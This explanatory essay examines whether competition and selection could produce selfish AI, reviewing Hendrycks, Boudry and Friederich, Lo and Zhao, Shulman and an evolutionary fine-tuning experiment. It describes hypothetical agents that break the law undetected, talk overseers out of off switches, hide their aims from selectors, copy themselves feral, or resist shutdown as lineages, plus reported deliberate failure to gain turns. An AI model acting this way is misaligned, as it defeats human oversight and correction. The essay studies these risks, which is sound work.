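In his main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it will generally do better. Companies then stop checking agents that have worked well for months, and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some agents persuade their overseers that having an off switch makes an agent less reliable, or become essential to a power grid. These agents are harder to remove, so they stay in use. A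 careful developer can't prevent this alone, because other developers' agents will outcompete its own. This selection could also happen fast, since a generation of AI systems might eventually last minutes.

Hendrycks's argument that selection favours agents less constrained by the law is plausible where offences are likely to go unnoticed. He supposes that such an agent weighs the possible fines against the profits. If regulators catch enough offences and the fines are high enough, the agent will obey the law too and have no advantage for selection to act on.

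His definition of "selfish" is a bigger problem. He means behaviour that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends, and says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A perfectly obedient booking program that replaces travel agents might therefore count as selfish, even if it never resisted being switched off. Competition could fill the economy with AI that is selfish by this definition without producing any system that wants to survive.

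### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales from clearly Darwinian to marginal. The scales include how faithfully traits are copied and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than others.

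| | Clearly Darwinian evolution | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly small, random changes | Planned changes, some of them large |
| Inheritance | From parents | Also from rivals' methods and products |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and breeding without a planner | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important, and compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and have favoured meek, obedient ones. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness.

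Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then concludes that the resulting systems will be selfish by relying on what happens in the wild, where no one chooses which organisms reproduce. The accusation seems fair. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. That may be true when biologists ask whether selection is happening, but the distinction matters a great deal when they predict which traits selection will favour.

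Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

A harder problem is that breeders can select only for traits they notice. A dog can't fake a gentle temperament for years to be allowed to breed, but an AI system that understood how people were choosing might hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where its selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it.

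This reply is incomplete because culling, like repeated testing during training, can favour models whose misbehaviour is hard to spot, even if none of them has a motive to conceal it.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when inspection fails in this way. In their example, some AI systems serve only themselves, and others give up 10% of their growth to help people. A third group gives up 15% to look helpful to inspectors, and a fourth gives up 20% to spread where inspectors can't reach. The inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems in the first two groups and reduce the growth of any system they judge to be self-serving.

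The systems that really help grow fastest only if this penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, openly self-serving systems grow faster than helpful ones. Above it, mistaken penalties slow the helpful systems' growth so much that the impostors overtake them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that breeding for docility can work and that harsher culling can make it fail.

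### Customers as breeders

Developers and their customers both select among AI systems. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

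This kind of selection works best when customers suffer from a product's faults and can recognise them. Airline passengers, for example, are harmed when their plane crashes. But a company whose AI sales agent deceives people may profit from the deception, and someone whose chatbot flatters them may enjoy the flattery.

OpenAI's treatment of its model GPT-4o may be a case of selection through users. In August 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and others because they had built their work around it. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-4o apparently returned to service because it had a trait that made people fond of it.

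This is very weak evidence of natural selection. It is a single case, and it isn't clear which trait mattered. GPT-4o had never disappeared, because software developers could still use it through a separate service. Nothing suggests that it had cultivated its users in order to survive. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Soon after the protests, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. This is slightly better evidence, since a trait that users liked passed to a successor, but the company chose to pass it on. OpenAI doesn't always keep traits that users like. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, even though the users who tried it in early tests had seemed to like it.

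### How AI systems could go feral

Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their breeding, and feral when they escape that control and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if the copies also varied and competed for computing power or money, selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

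Someone might deliberately set up natural selection among AI systems. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of military robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors. Such selection could also happen through an accidental release.

AI systems could come partly under natural selection while people still control the computers they run on. A developer might let its models design and choose their successors. A company under pressure from rivals might release whichever models sold best and stop checking how they behaved. In both cases, people would no longer be selecting the models for docility.

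Boudry and Friederich doubt that even independent AI systems would undergo blind selection, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. Their argument is convincing for one system with no rivals. If there were many systems, each could plan its successors carefully and competition among them could still produce a result that none had planned. Boudry and Friederich recognise that this happens among companies.

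### What would be trying to survive?

The word "want" in the following table means only that selection would favour units that acted as if they had the goal.

| Unit | How it becomes more common | What it would "want" if selection on it ruled |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Users prolong it, or developers use it to train later models | To hold attention and be saved |
| A running copy | It keeps running and produces more copies | To avoid being ended and to copy itself |
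| A set of weights | Companies run more copies of it for longer | To be used widely and never replaced or retrained |
| A model family | Developers base new versions on its data and methods | To have successors, even if each version is retired |
| A company | It grows, and others imitate it | To have models that sell well and are cheap to replace |

Selection can build up a trait only among units that differ in ways they pass on. Copies of the same weights hardly differ in this way, so copies that resist being shut down can't gradually replace copies that accept it. Conversations pass on their features only if developers train on them, in which case the selection is part of training. Companies do differ, but there are few of them, and they seldom have anything like offspring.

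Sets of weights differ from one another, and developers carry many of a model's traits into its next version. A single set of weights therefore resembles an organism, and a model family resembles a lineage. For now, the family is the most plausible unit for selection to shape over many generations. Since a family can gain from replacing its old versions, selection on families wouldn't favour models that each have a strong wish to survive. That could change if copies of a model kept their own memories, updated their own weights and could reproduce, because they would then differ in ways they could pass on.

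Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, made a related argument about human minds in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He supposed that engineers could simulate a person's brain in software and copy the simulation cheaply. An employer could then train one simulated worker, save it, start a fresh copy for each job and delete the copy afterwards.

Copying a worker for one job and then deleting the copy works only if the copy accepts deletion. Suppose the job takes one hour, and a copy that objects to deletion has to be left running for another nine. That copy uses ten times as much computing power, so employers will mostly run copies of people who don't object. Those people's copies will soon be far more numerous, though each exists only briefly. By Hamilton's rule, fresh copies should be about as ready to die for one another as the cells of a body are.

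Shulman thought such pressures could produce *superorganisms*, groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He saw that they might be dangerous, because members who trusted one another and didn't fear deletion could coordinate unusually well, including against everyone else. Similarly, a model that accepts the end of one copy might belong to a lineage that acts to preserve itself. Most shutdown tests wouldn't reveal this, because they threaten only one copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced a closer test when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and it still complied.

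### Helping people as insurance

If selection acts on lineages, it might even favour helping humans. Lo and Zhao model a population of AI *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power running a model. Instances in the same lineage share a heritable policy. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes three months to a year.

A lineage's *type* is *f*, the probability that each of its instances spends some of its resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call *aligned* behaviour. An instance that doesn't help spends everything on its own replication. In a normal generation, helping reduces an instance's number of successors by a fraction *c*. But each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a fault in shared weights, that hits every instance at once. People then decide which instances to restore, and if they favour those that helped, helping improves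 a lineage's chance of surviving the shock.

Suppose shocks occur in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, a self-serving instance has two successors and a helpful instance has 1.8, because helping reduces the number by 10%. After a shock, a helpful instance has one successor and a self-serving instance has none, because nobody restores it. The table shows how many instances would descend from each original instance after 20 generations.

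| Share of the lineage that helps | After no shocks | After one shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049,000 | 0 |
| Half | 376,000 | 99,000 |
| All | 127,000 | 71,000 |

The self-serving lineage has the most successors per generation on average, 1.9 compared with 1.83 for the mixed lineage. But it dies out at the first shock, and a shock will come eventually. What matters in the long run is therefore the expected *logarithm* of growth, which in this example is

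*p* log(*fh*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*)),

where *h* is the number of successors of a restored instance and *m* is the number for a self-serving instance in a normal generation. This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or one half. Some desert plants hedge in a similar way, with some of their seeds staying dormant even in a wet year in case a drought kills the seedlings.

The insurance is worth less if people restore the wrong instances or the lineage can recover without them. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a helpful instance and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-serving one. Let *a* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can offer. The best share of helpful instances is then

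*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, selection stops favouring any helpful behaviour if *s* falls to about 0.74, or if *a* reaches about 0.53.

Lo and Zhao identify several ways the arrangement could break down. Lineages may provide for their own recovery once that takes fewer resources than earning human help. A growing AI population may spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. People may leave the effort of rewarding helpful systems to others, since everyone shares the benefit. Selection may favour some helpful behaviour, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. People could avoid relying on shocks by rewarding helpful instances in normal generations too. If the extra reward made up for what they lost by helping, selection would favour lineages that always helped.

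The model assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same weights. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite case, in which all instances make the same choice in each generation. A lineage then can't hedge by mixing helping and not helping, so selection normally favours either always or never helping. In the example, the self-reliance needed to eliminate helping falls from about 0.53 to about 0.16.

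They acknowledge other limits. They describe the effects of AI on human population growth with a simple formula and leave out most of what human institutions do. They usually assume that AI behaviour adapts to new conditions at once, though in their simulations adaptation typically took 12 to 45 human generations. They have no record of shocks from which to estimate *p*.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough helpful behaviour to sustain human growth in 2.4% of the combinations. That share rose to 36.4% when people also gave moderate rewards in normal generations. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities. Their model describes behaviour, so an instance that helps people in it does not necessarily want to help them or want its lineage to survive.

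### Storage as the only signal

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the usual training rewards with something closer to survival. They compare storage space to food, since data lasts longer when there is room for more backups. They placed each of three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, in a network of simulated computers and told it to find and free up space for future backups.

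The model explored its surroundings, listed strategies and wrote code to carry them out. If a run increased the available space, the researchers kept every step of it as training data. After collecting about 4,500 examples, they fine-tuned the original model on them and started again with the new version. They repeated this until each of the three lineages had 13 versions. The lineages used the same method up to the fifth version, then differed in their choice of training data.

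| Data used for later versions | Space freed by version 1 | Space freed by version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier data | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| The three most recent sets | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| The three best-scoring earlier sets | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The last lineage freed 11.6% at its tenth version and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues think that selecting for peak performance eroded the ordinary skills needed to combine strategies. But each method had only one lineage, and the lineages diverged before the methods did. The second versions freed 10.9%, 2.8% and 4.6%, so chance may explain much of the final difference.

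Later versions also wrote code that failed more often at the first attempt, even though they freed more space. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to fail deliberately, because an error gave them more turns to explore. The training data included the failed first attempts from successful runs, so a simpler possibility is that the models learned to fail along with whatever made those runs succeed.

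The experiment shows that a model can get better at a task when its developers keep only the behaviour that had a measurable effect on its surroundings. It doesn't show a survival goal evolving through selection, because the prompt told the models what to do. The researchers' software produced every successor, even for the poor twelfth version of the collapsing lineage. Selection therefore acted on records of behaviour, and the models didn't compete to reproduce.

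Dodgson and colleagues also didn't test whether any version would resist being shut down. An experiment closer to natural selection would leave the goal out of the prompt and give more successors to the models that secured more storage. After many generations, researchers could let the survivors prevent their own deletion, even though doing so would somewhat impair their other work, and see whether they did so more often than the original model.
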